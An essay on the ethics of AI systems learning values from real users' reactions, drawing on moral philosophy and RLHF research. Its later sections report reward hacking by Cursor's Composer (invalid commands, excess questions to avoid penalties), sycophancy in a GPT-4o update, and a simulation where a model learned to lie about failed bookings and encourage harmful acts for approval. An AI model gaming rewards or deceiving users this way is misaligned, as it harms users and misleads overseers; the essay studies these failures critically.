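# Should AI learn its values by experiment? Moral trial and error, and the ethics of testing values on people

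## What does it mean for an AI to test its values on the world?

An AI system that advises people or acts on their behalf needs some standard for telling better actions from worse ones. Its developers can fix that standard in advance, or they can let the system revise it based on what its actions do, roughly as a person comes to doubt a habit after seeing how it affects others. Revision is attractive because nobody can be sure of having written down the right values the first time. But while the system learns, some people live with the results of values that may be wrong. Whether the benefit justifies that risk depends partly on whether a system can learn anything about values from consequences, and partly on what anyone may do to other people to find out.

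Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she is about to leave her job and put her savings into a café. Her figures show that the rent is far too high for the number of customers she expects. The assistant can tell her that nerves are normal and the idea has charm, and give her a checklist for opening day. Or it can tell her frankly that, on these figures, the café will lose money every month. Every sentence of the reassuring reply may be true, but it leaves out the rent. Because the same model answers everyone, how it responds to her is close to a rule for all its other users, including a man who plans to stop taking his medicine. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that no single default could fit all their preferences.

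### Values, rewards and learning

A *value* is a standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse. For example, an agent might hold that it is better to hurt someone's feelings than to let them lose their savings. An *agent policy* is an AI's rule for choosing actions in whatever situation it faces. Engineers usually call this a "policy", but the longer name avoids confusion with government policy. A *reward function* is a rule that scores an AI's actions or their results, and *reinforcement learning* is training that makes high-scoring actions more likely.

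A reward function can easily fail to match the value behind it. If a developer cares about frankness but rewards a thumbs-up, training will make thumbs-ups more common, even if the answers become no franker.

Chat assistants get much of their manner from training on human feedback. In the basic method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert illustrates the effect with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the warm one calls the stress normal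 and suggests a single practice run. The difference is one of style, since even the blunt reply offers reassurance by opening with "You'll be fine". The café case is about content, however warmly an assistant breaks the news about the rent.

Developers rely on human judgement where they have no answer key. Lambert contrasts asking which of two poems about a goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. Developers use the same training method for questions about frankness as for the poems, but the method does not settle whether those questions are matters of taste or whether people can be plainly wrong about them.

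This kind of training can use old data or fresh data. In *offline* learning, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, developers have only a set of preferences collected beforehand. In *online* learning, they gather more as they go. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the current agent policy generates new data, and then both the reward estimate and the policy change before the next round. Developers gather new data because the old data may cover some kinds of reply poorly. If nearly every stored reply to a would-be café owner is reassuring, no amount of computation will reveal how people would have reacted to frank ones.

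The people who compare answers in such a loop may be paid annotators, who know the purpose of their work. The moral difficulty starts when they are members of the public. From here on, *online reinforcement learning* mostly means learning from the results of a system's own current behaviour towards real users. *Deployment feedback* means the signals from real use, such as ratings, complaints and return visits.

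A learner of this sort must choose between *exploitation*, taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and *exploration*, trying another action to learn from it. Suppose the assistant has sent a thousand reassuring replies and ten frank ones, and 80 per cent of the reassuring replies earned a thumbs-up, compared with five of the frank ones. If it only exploits, it will never send another frank reply, even though ten ratings are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent. Estimating that rate to within five points would take nearly 400 frank replies, each sent to someone who, on the evidence at the time, was more likely to be pleased by a reassuring one. A learner exploring in a video game loses only points, but here the losses fall on other people.

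### Testing a fact, testing a value, and trying out a life

Whether frank advice upsets people is a factual question. An AI assistant's makers could answer it by sending frank replies to some users and reassuring ones to others, then counting how many in each group were upset. The count would not settle whether it is right to be frank when it upsets people. Suppose frank replies upset three people in ten and save one in twenty from losing their money. Two of the assistant's makers can accept both numbers and still disagree about which reply is right. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, calls this uncertainty about "the fundamental moral significance of those facts", rather than about the facts themselves.

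*Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) argues that people can reduce moral uncertainty by acting as well as by thinking. A *moral experiment*, in this sense, is an action that someone takes partly to learn whether that kind of action is right. *Moral information* is evidence that should change how much one believes a moral claim. In the paper's main example, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unfortunate new dress. You usually lie, but this time you tell the truth. Exactly as you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes, so you learn nothing new about Alice. But you had expected to feel that you had done something wrong, and you don't, so you become less confident that telling the truth in such cases is wrong.

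Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, as Popper and Hänni acknowledge. When you criticise someone bluntly, they may be more upset than you expected, which is a factual surprise, and you may also change your mind about whether you should have done it. The assistant's case would nearly always be mixed in this way. It is also harder to say what counts as evidence in the assistant's case than in Alice's. In the dress example, the evidence is the truth-teller's own reaction afterwards, whereas for the assistant it could be the considered view of users, that of staff who read the conversations, or the model's own assessment, and these may not agree. A claim that an AI has tested a value therefore means little unless we know whose judgement was used as evidence.

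A moral experiment also carries a real risk of doing wrong. Popper and Hänni point out that if you were already sure an action was fine, you would learn little about whether it was wrong by trying it, so you can learn much only when there is a fair chance that it is wrong.

Some definitions of a moral experiment are loose enough to include one person's honest remark to a friend. Klenk and Van de Poel (2021), in *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments*, reserve the term for a collective process that gives two or more otherwise similar groups different experiences of a moral problem, with an institution to gather, discuss and interpret the findings. A company that sends two versions of a reply to two groups and compares the ratings meets only part of that standard, because it has no body responsible for interpreting what the results mean morally. The looser definition is more useful for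 AI, if only because so much of what companies do would fail the stricter one.

Both kinds of moral experiment differ from the "experiments of living" that John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wanted people to be free to try out unusual ways of life, "at their own risk and peril" and "short of injury to others", to find out in practice what those ways were worth. Someone who asks the assistant for a month of merciless criticism, to see whether it improves her work, is running an experiment of that kind, because she chose it and bears the result. If the company switches merciless criticism on for everybody, it is also experimenting, but the risk falls on users who didn't choose it, so the experiment doesn't meet Mill's condition.

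### What the assistant could learn from

Ratings are the quickest source. They are plentiful and easy to collect, but they record how a reply felt shortly after it arrived, which is a poor time to judge advice about a café that will not open until spring. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update's training included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. The extra signal was one of several changes, and OpenAI thought the combination was to blame. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention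 to how people's use of the product changes over time.

The assistant could instead wait for later outcomes, such as whether the café is still open after a year. But if a frank reply talks the woman out of opening, there is no café to check. The developers would have to follow everyone who received either reply, including those who gave up. They would also have to assign the replies at random, because otherwise the people who got frank answers might simply have had worse plans. Finally, they would have to choose which outcome counts. Scoring replies by how much of their savings people kept, for example, assumes that the money matters more than having tried.

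Alternatively, the assistant could ask people before replying whether they want encouragement or a search for problems. This exposes nobody to a reply they did not want, although people may say they want honesty and then rate it poorly when they get it. The assistant could also ask afterwards, once the results are known, which reply the person would rather have had. This is slower but probably more informative, because it asks people to judge how the assistant treated them. It is still one person's judgement, and both the woman who lost her savings and the woman who dropped her dream have reasons to make peace with what happened.

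### Who runs the experiment

The experimenter may be the AI system itself. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argued that the risks of systems that experiment on users autonomously had received too little attention compared with the controversies over experiments on platforms such as Facebook. In the café case, the software would choose, with no employee involved, to give this woman the frank reply today because it is unsure how frank replies turn out.

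A more familiar case is a company testing versions of its product. An *A/B test* gives randomly chosen groups different versions and compares the results. OpenAI says it runs one on a small number of users before each update. For the flattering model, the test suggested that people liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. People made all of these decisions, whereas a system that explored on its own would have made some of them itself.

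A public authority can experiment too. An employment office might offer the frank version of the assistant in half its districts and the reassuring version in the rest. Governments have run comparable experiments without AI. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) mentions the American income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, which used control groups to measure a policy's effects.

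The roles overlap, since a company may write software that chooses who gets which reply, and a government may buy it. But the differences still matter to the people affected. A customer who knows about a test can stop using the product, while someone claiming benefits usually has nowhere else to go. Customers often don't know about the test, though. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, a study of technology trials in streets, homes and online platforms, notes that people can become research subjects without their knowledge just by going about their day.

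### Three positions

Popper and Hänni want more moral experiment. Moral information is a public good, because others can use what one person learns without using it up, and it is hard to keep them from learning it. People will therefore produce too little of it unless society encourages them. Popper and Hänni would be lenient with moral pioneers who err, particularly in new fields, and they think people should experiment intensely with AI now, before the stakes grow. They make an exception for anything that raises the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. On this view, a company that never tries frankness deprives others of what they could have learned from the attempt.

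Others hold that nobody should experiment on real populations without consent. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose textbook first appeared in 1983, treated engineering as a form of social experimentation and made informed consent the main test of whether it is acceptable. Where nobody can identify everyone at risk, they would accept publishing the relevant information widely and getting consent from a group that represents people in the same position. Popper and Hänni themselves take seriously the objection behind this rule, that a moral experiment may victimise someone now for the sake of other people later. The woman with the café, for example, did not volunteer to help improve the advice that strangers will get next year.

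Van de Poel would allow experiments under conditions. He thinks the consent rule is too strict, because it gives every affected person a veto however large the benefit to society, and because the information people need to consent to a new technology sometimes does not exist yet. He also thinks that releasing such a technology is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one. He therefore draws his conditions from four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and favours gradual introduction with close monitoring. Mollen likewise doubts that consent and the right to withdraw can be fully preserved outside the laboratory, and argues that trials in everyday settings need their own research ethics rules. This approach would permit the assistant a small trial of frank replies, provided that someone monitored how people fared and could stop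 it.

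## Can consequences show that a value is mistaken?

A small trial of frank replies would show how often people took offence and how often they kept their savings. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such results could also show that frankness is right or wrong. If the results cannot show this, an AI system that revises its behaviour after seeing what happens is only getting better at pursuing values it already had, and the people it experiments on bear the risk only so that it can learn facts.

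### Values as hypotheses

Mill thought that people could prove the worth of a way of life by living it. Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) treats Mill's own life as the model case. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasures differ only in amount, and trained him to work for Bentham's reforms. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all those reforms came about, and he sank into a depression. Poetry helped him recover. On Anderson's reading, the breakdown was evidence against Bentham's account of what is good, and the recovery was evidence for a richer one in which some goods, such as beauty and dignity, rank above others.

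In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Schliesser (2024) notes how first-personal this kind of test is. Mill held the theory, lived by it and judged the result. With an AI assistant, by contrast, the company chooses the value, the model acts on it, and a stranger, such as a café owner, lives with the consequences.

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) turned this idea into a general method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains, he took a value judgement to be a kind of prediction that if you act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and you will value them. Someone who loves ice cream but gets a stomach ache from it may discover that lactose is the cause, compare taking pills with switching to lactose-free ice cream, and end up wanting something different from before. Such a prediction can fail because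 the consequences don't follow, which is a factual mistake, or because they do follow but turn out not to be worth having. According to Welchman's *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010), Dewey held that value judgements can be true or false in a practical sense, but he did not accept that there are specifically moral facts for them to describe.

Dewey based this on his own theory of psychology, in which people act from impulse and habit until something blocks them, and only then stop to reflect. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives a newer account based on learning theory. A learner forms an expectation, compares it with what happens, and uses the difference to correct it. Reinforcement learning does this for rewards, and Bayesian learning does it for beliefs by shifting probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the evidence. Railton argues that children use both to build a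 model of the people around them, including what helps and hurts those people. On this view, moral intuitions are outputs of the model, and people may be unable to explain them, much as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is odd without being able to state the rule it breaks.

Some of Railton's evidence concerns children who reject what adults tell them. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures treat hurting someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and they resist when an adult's new rule calls for harming others. From about six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they cite animal suffering more than children from vegetarian homes do. If Railton is right about how this happens, experience can lead a child to reject a value that the rest of the family lives by.

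It is less clear that experience makes the child's values *better*. Railton avoids choosing between moral theories. He counts learning as moral when it leads to judgements that are, among other things, impartial, consistent, independent of authority and concerned with harm and benefit. Anyone who rejects one of those standards can agree that the child's values have changed without agreeing that they have improved. Greene (2017), replying to an earlier paper by Railton, suggests that some intuitions we experience as duties may only reflect the limits of what emotional learning can compute, in which case a sophisticated learning process could still give wrong answers.

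### Why act, when one can imagine?

Much moral philosophy relies on imaginary cases, which hurt nobody. Popper and Hänni don't want to replace them, but they think that acting can teach things that imagining does not. In an imaginary emergency, you can stop thinking at any time and nobody dies, so there is less pressure to work out the right answer. You can also say that you would never sacrifice one life for five just because you would like to be that sort of person, whereas acting on that answer in a real case would mean five deaths instead of one.

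Thought experiments also leave things out, because people build them from the moral ideas they already have and are unlikely to include a consideration they have never noticed. Popper and Hänni borrow a term from machine learning, *representation learning*, for the way real cases can teach someone which considerations a situation contains, before they decide how to weigh them. For example, I might think only about justice until dealing with an actual offender makes me see that mercy matters too. This seems to me the best of their reasons, because more careful thinking is a much less reliable way to fix this problem.

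They also try to show that the argument does not depend on one view of what morality is. A realist, who believes in moral facts independent of our opinions, might say that a soldier who sees others die perceives something about the value of life. He could learn this from experience even if moral truths don't depend on experience, just as children learn arithmetic by counting on their fingers. An anti-realist, who denies that such facts exist, can say that the soldier finds out what he cares about by seeing what he cares about in a particular situation. But "mistaken" then has the weaker meaning of mistaken by the soldier's own standards, which may not apply to anyone else, and an assistant that advises hundreds of millions of people would need more than that.

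Popper and Hänni raise an awkward objection to their own view. If you can describe an experiment clearly enough to say in advance how each result should change your mind, perhaps you could have reached the conclusion by thought alone. They reply that a clear enough thinker might have arrived at special relativity before the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the "ether" that supposedly carried light, but that the theory was much easier to see afterwards. This is plausible, though it makes experiments an aid to slow thinkers, and a fast thinker might need fewer.

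### What people do when the choice seems real

Popper and Hänni turn to the trolley problem for evidence that real cases differ from imagined ones. In the problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a version with mice for *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

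The students who only imagined the choice were twice as likely as those who faced it to leave the single mouse alone. Each student in the laboratory had judged ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier, and those answers did not predict who would press the button. Bostyn suggests in Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) that people facing an imaginary case can pick the most socially acceptable answer because they won't have to live with the consequences. This fits Popper and Hänni's point about answers that have no consequences for the person giving them.

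However, the comparison is imperfect. The 83 were the remaining students in the pool, and they were given the mouse dilemma straight after the imaginary ones, without the delay that the others had. The laboratory students may also have doubted that the shocks were real, which is presumably why the experimenters asked them about it. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that this was not the first real-life test. In some earlier versions, which Railton cites, the choice affected actual aid to needy children.

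Virtual reality studies give more mixed results. Patil and colleagues (2014) compared a written trolley problem with a three-dimensional one. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, people were more willing to sacrifice one for many in the virtual version, and more physically aroused. But *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* notes that the virtual version ran on an ordinary desktop screen and showed the train running people over, which may have drawn attention to the deaths and away from the act of causing them. It also describes an experiment by Navarrete and colleagues with more immersive equipment, in which about 90 per cent approved of the sacrifice, the same as in written studies. In *Virtual Morality*, however, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found that two different groups of people made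 more sacrificial choices in virtual reality than on paper.

People sometimes choose differently when a choice looks or feels real, but that does not tell us which choice was better. A student watching a countdown may see the situation more clearly than one filling in a form, or may panic. These comparisons also do not show learning, since nobody revised a moral view after seeing the consequences. Popper and Hänni acknowledged in 2023 that they knew of no experiment on this kind of learning.

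*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,328 people faced realistic dilemmas where a moral rule conflicted with cost–benefit reasoning. Participants made 13 choices and read what happened after each. For a randomly chosen half, following the rule always turned out well and weighing costs and benefits always turned out badly. For the rest, the outcomes were reversed.

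In the first experiment, when weighing harms against benefits led to better outcomes, the share of people choosing that approach rose from 52 per cent on the first dilemma to 68 per cent on the last. When following rules led to better outcomes, that share fell from 56 to 44 per cent. What people learned also affected their real donations and their moral convictions outside the task, including in what they believed was an unrelated study by other researchers.

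This is good evidence that outcomes can change how people make moral decisions, but much weaker evidence that outcomes can show which way of deciding is right. The two groups learned opposite lessons because the experimenters had written scenarios in which opposite ways of deciding ended well. Both groups could learn only because they already recognised some endings as good and others as bad.

### Who scores the result?

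The usual complaint against Dewey is that someone has to judge consequences by some value, so testing a value by its consequences seems to take for granted what the test was supposed to check.

Dewey accepted that every such judgement takes some values for granted, but he denied that it must always be the same ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who wants to reach a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, and her balance is poor, so she decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. Here she uses her fear of injury to judge the value of reaching the lake. After missing too many lakes, she might instead judge the fear by its consequences and decide that she is too timid.

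I find this convincing as far as it goes, since we can check one thermometer against another without having a perfect one. But it does not guarantee that two people who start with different values will come to agree, however carefully they revise them. LaCroix and Luccioni, writing in 2025 about benchmarks for "ethical" AI, argue that no neutral ethical measure is possible, and that developers should instead say which values they are measuring and whose they are. A moral experiment could be reported in the same way. Its results might show that frank replies failed by the standards of the people who received them, but concluding that frank replies are wrong would be a further step.

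Dewey's reply also works only for a mind with more than one value. The walker could weigh her fear against her wish to see the lake. A system trained only to win approval has no other value to weigh against approval. It could learn that one kind of reassurance earns more approval than another, but nothing in its experience would count as evidence that approval was the wrong thing to want.

### Many trials, one mistake

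Even a learner with several values can go wrong in the same way every time. Popper and Hänni concede that ten experiments with the same flaw should change our minds much less than ten with unrelated flaws. Suppose people rate frank replies 15 percentage points lower on the day they receive them than they would a year later. With 10,000 ratings, the random error shrinks to about one point either way, but the estimate is still 15 points too low, so collecting more data only makes the developers more confident in the wrong number.

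Popper and Hänni mention a bias toward caring more about victims we can observe. Here that would count against frankness, because the user who felt insulted complains right away, while the man who lost his savings after a cheerful reply may never connect the loss to the reply.

Railton faces the same difficulty with children, each of whom learns from one family in one part of society. Many absorb their society's prejudices by about the age of six, sometimes including prejudices against their own group. He thinks the remedy is a different sample of experience, and the best evidence he cites is for contact in which people from different groups work together towards a shared goal. He also points to attitudes towards gay people, which changed within a few decades, once gay people were more open and others realised that gay people had been part of their lives all along.

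For the assistant, the equivalent would be to vary who judges the replies and when. Users on the day, the same users a year later, and debt advisers who see failed businesses all have biases, but probably not the same ones. Agreement among them would therefore be stronger evidence than another 10,000 ratings, though it would not expose a prejudice they all shared.

### When the judges change

Sometimes the thing being tested changes the standards of the people who judge it. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, discuss the contraceptive pill, which helped replace chastity and fidelity with privacy and reproductive autonomy as the values people appealed to in public arguments about sex. Someone who judged the pill after that shift would tend to approve of it, partly because the pill had helped form her standards. An AI assistant could have a similar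 effect on a smaller scale. After two years of reassuring replies, people might find a frank one rude and rate it lower, and the company would conclude that it had been right to have the assistant reassure them.

Dewey expected experience to alter what people prize, so the change itself would not have troubled him. He asked whether people had a reason for the new liking. Unlike someone who has merely got used to a wine, a connoisseur can say what she likes about it and has tasted enough to be fairly confident that she will still like it as she gets to know it better.

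Nickel and colleagues draw a related contrast between moral changes that spread quietly, almost by contagion, and those that go through a period of open uncertainty and argument. They use it to explain why some technologies are so disruptive, but I think it can also help separate good changes from bad ones, because an argument leaves behind reasons that other people can examine. Developers could also record what users think of frankness before the trial, and ask people who rarely use the assistant. Neither group would be neutral, but at least the product would not have shaped their standards. The problem is worse if the system can gain by influencing the people who judge it.

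### Questions that give no feedback

Some values concern results that nobody running the trial will see. Popper and Hänni accept that good evidence about actions affecting the far future may not exist until then, and they would encourage less experiment in that area. The assistant has a milder version of this problem. A café's success or failure will be clear in a year or two, but it might take a generation to see whether people who always ask an assistant lose the habit of judging their own plans. The consequences of an option that was never tried can't be observed at all, which is one reason Dewey held that even the best-confirmed value judgement is provisional.

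Experience may be able to test a shorter-term version of part of a claim about the distant future. For instance, people do find out at sixty what it is like to live with a choice they made carelessly at thirty, and this might teach them something about discounting later harms. But that experience is far removed from the question of what we owe people who will live in a thousand years, which we have to answer almost entirely by argument.

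### What would an AI have in place of intuition?

When you told Alice the truth about her dress, the evidence was the gap between the guilt you expected and the guilt you felt. Maier and colleagues use the same idea in their model of moral learning and call the gap a *moral prediction error*. It is the difference between how right or wrong a decision seems afterwards and how well the way of deciding was expected to do. To learn this way, an AI would need some way of judging its decisions afterwards that could give a different result from the one it expected.

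Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, suggest three sources for a machine's moral reward: other people's reactions, the machine's own reflection on what it did, and the example of admirable people. Reactions have all the same problems as ratings. Examples are only as good as the judgment of whoever picks them. Reflection is the closest of the three to intuition, and today's language models can assess whether a conversation went well. But if the same training produced both the reply and the review, the two are likely to share mistakes, and the review will seldom reveal anything unexpected. Reviews would be more useful if they came from a separately trained model, or if people checked them against their own judgments.

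It may not matter that a machine doesn't feel guilt. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that a system could respond well to what matters morally if it modelled other people's inner states accurately and gave their goals weight for their own sake. He compares this to translating the line "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", where a system can choose "yesteryear" over "previous years" without feeling nostalgia. An AI can plausibly learn this modelling from data. It is harder to learn from data how much weight to give the woman's dream against her bank balance, because that weight is what people dispute.

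### Back to the café

Suppose the assistant's makers write down before the trial that they expect frank replies to upset three people in ten and save one in twenty from losing their money, and that they think frankness is right on those figures. They can tell whether a result bears on that value or only on the facts by asking whether someone who had known all the figures in advance would still have had to change their mind.

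If frank replies upset six people in ten, the makers may well give up on frankness. But they would have made the same choice beforehand had they known the figure. So they have corrected a forecast, and their view of how to weigh hurt against money has not changed. The same is true if they find that frank replies save one person in a hundred.

Now suppose the figures come out as expected, but the staff who read the conversations react in a way they did not foresee. They had thought the reassuring replies were kind, but after reading a few hundred they find them condescending, because the assistant seems to have decided that these people could not cope with the truth. This reaction does bear on the value, though it is not *purely* moral evidence. "Condescending" both describes a reply and criticises it, and the staff may also have noticed something about the wording. Popper and Hänni think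 experience is especially instructive where such mixed concepts are involved.

Or suppose that a year later most of the people who kept their savings say they would rather have opened the café and failed. The financial results were as predicted, so this too counts against the makers' view of what the money was worth, if people's considered wishes are a guide to how we should treat them. That assumption is itself a value, and a different kind of trial might cast doubt on it.

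The most useful result could be a complaint nobody had planned for. Users might say they could take the bad news, but had not asked for a verdict and did not think it was the assistant's place to give one. The makers had been weighing hurt feelings against lost savings, and neither measure shows whether the assistant should have asked first. Dewey would have the makers reconsider what the problem is before adjusting their solution, as a doctor reconsiders the diagnosis when a treatment fails.

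## What happens when models are trained on users' reactions?

The makers of the café assistant could rethink the problem because somebody read the complaints. With a popular product, software does most of the reading, and it turns each reaction into a number that training is meant to increase. Cursor sells an AI-assisted code editor, and its model, Composer, writes and changes programs on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trains Composer on what users do with the results.

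### A new version every five hours

The cycle starts when Cursor gives its customers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The editor records how they respond, including whether they keep the code that Composer wrote and whether they send dissatisfied replies. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these exchanges and converts them into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

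Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs regression tests to check that it has not become worse at things the old one did well. One of these tests is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of the company's own engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If the new version passes, Cursor releases it and starts the cycle again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

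The speed matters because reactions to an old version are poor evidence about a new one. If Composer has already stopped doing something annoying, training it further on old complaints may make it overcorrect.

Cursor still trains Composer mainly on simulated coding sessions. But the user who gives instructions and judges the results is much harder to simulate than a computer, and training on real users removes that guesswork. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day, so it does not need large ones.

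Coding is well suited to this kind of learning. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, and they can often run the code to see whether it works. The woman with the café can't check the advice she gets so quickly.

### Do users catch cheating?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward function without doing what its designers wanted. In one of two cases Cursor reports, its model Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, so the model could avoid a bad score by issuing one. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

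In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it never wrote. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too many questions, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the drop through their monitoring and changed the reward function.

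Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

This is true when users can see the failure and their annoyance affects the reward. A programmer who asked for an edit and got a fourth question can tell something is wrong. But the same programmer may keep code that runs well and contains a security flaw, and the loop will count that edit as a success. Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but in both of its examples it didn't. In the second, staff found the problem by watching a metric that the reward function left out.

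Users can reward a quirk even when it is obvious. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which about one message in a thousand receives. They used a million past examples to build a reward model that predicts hearts, and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. Then they gave three versions to the public, with at least a million prompts each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent over the baseline and lowered helpfulness scores by 4 per cent. A weight three times as large raised the rate by 28 per cent, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and lowered helpfulness scores by 16 per cent.

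The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so past messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which in one case kept saying goodbye to somebody typing gibberish. The researchers found the habit by reading the replies. Users could see these changes too, yet hearts still increased. They rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users can't test a reply the way they can test code by running it.

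### The update that users liked

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had the same weakness and reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the main one had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, including a new signal based on user ratings, had together weakened that restraint, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

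OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, as had the A/B test, whose result outweighed some testers' unease. But none of the automated tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and some of the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

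A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), later showed how much weight OpenAI had given usage figures. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people with over-the-top language. OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to return visits, saying they show the product is useful enough to come back to, which is often true, although flattery can also bring people back.

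The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but within days of its release OpenAI's most vocal users were complaining about it. One jokingly asked it whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. The reactions may have differed because a single compliment is pleasant, and people realize the compliments are empty only after getting several or seeing the ones other people get. A/B tests that add up reactions to separate replies will not capture that realization.

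OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted as too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody can tell from these cases how many would have been safe with a franker model, but they do suggest why average approval is the wrong way to detect this sort of harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all of them had a terrible experience with a new version, the overall approval rate would hardly change.

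OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to consider an early testing phase for volunteers, who would at least have consented. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. By October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and had circulated goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The company had learned to distrust approval as a training signal, but it was judging the product by daily use, a closely related measure.

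### Different answers for different people

The year before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that such training could produce worse behavior than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved replies more likely, and the updated model went into the next round. The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

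In one kind of simulated conversation, a user wanted to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In a second kind, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who did it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its ratings by changing what users did. This is related to the rigging problem in the next section. In a third, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views. In a fourth, users wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft and approved of replies that supported them, and the model learned to encourage them. These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the model explored only through the ordinary random variation in its answers.

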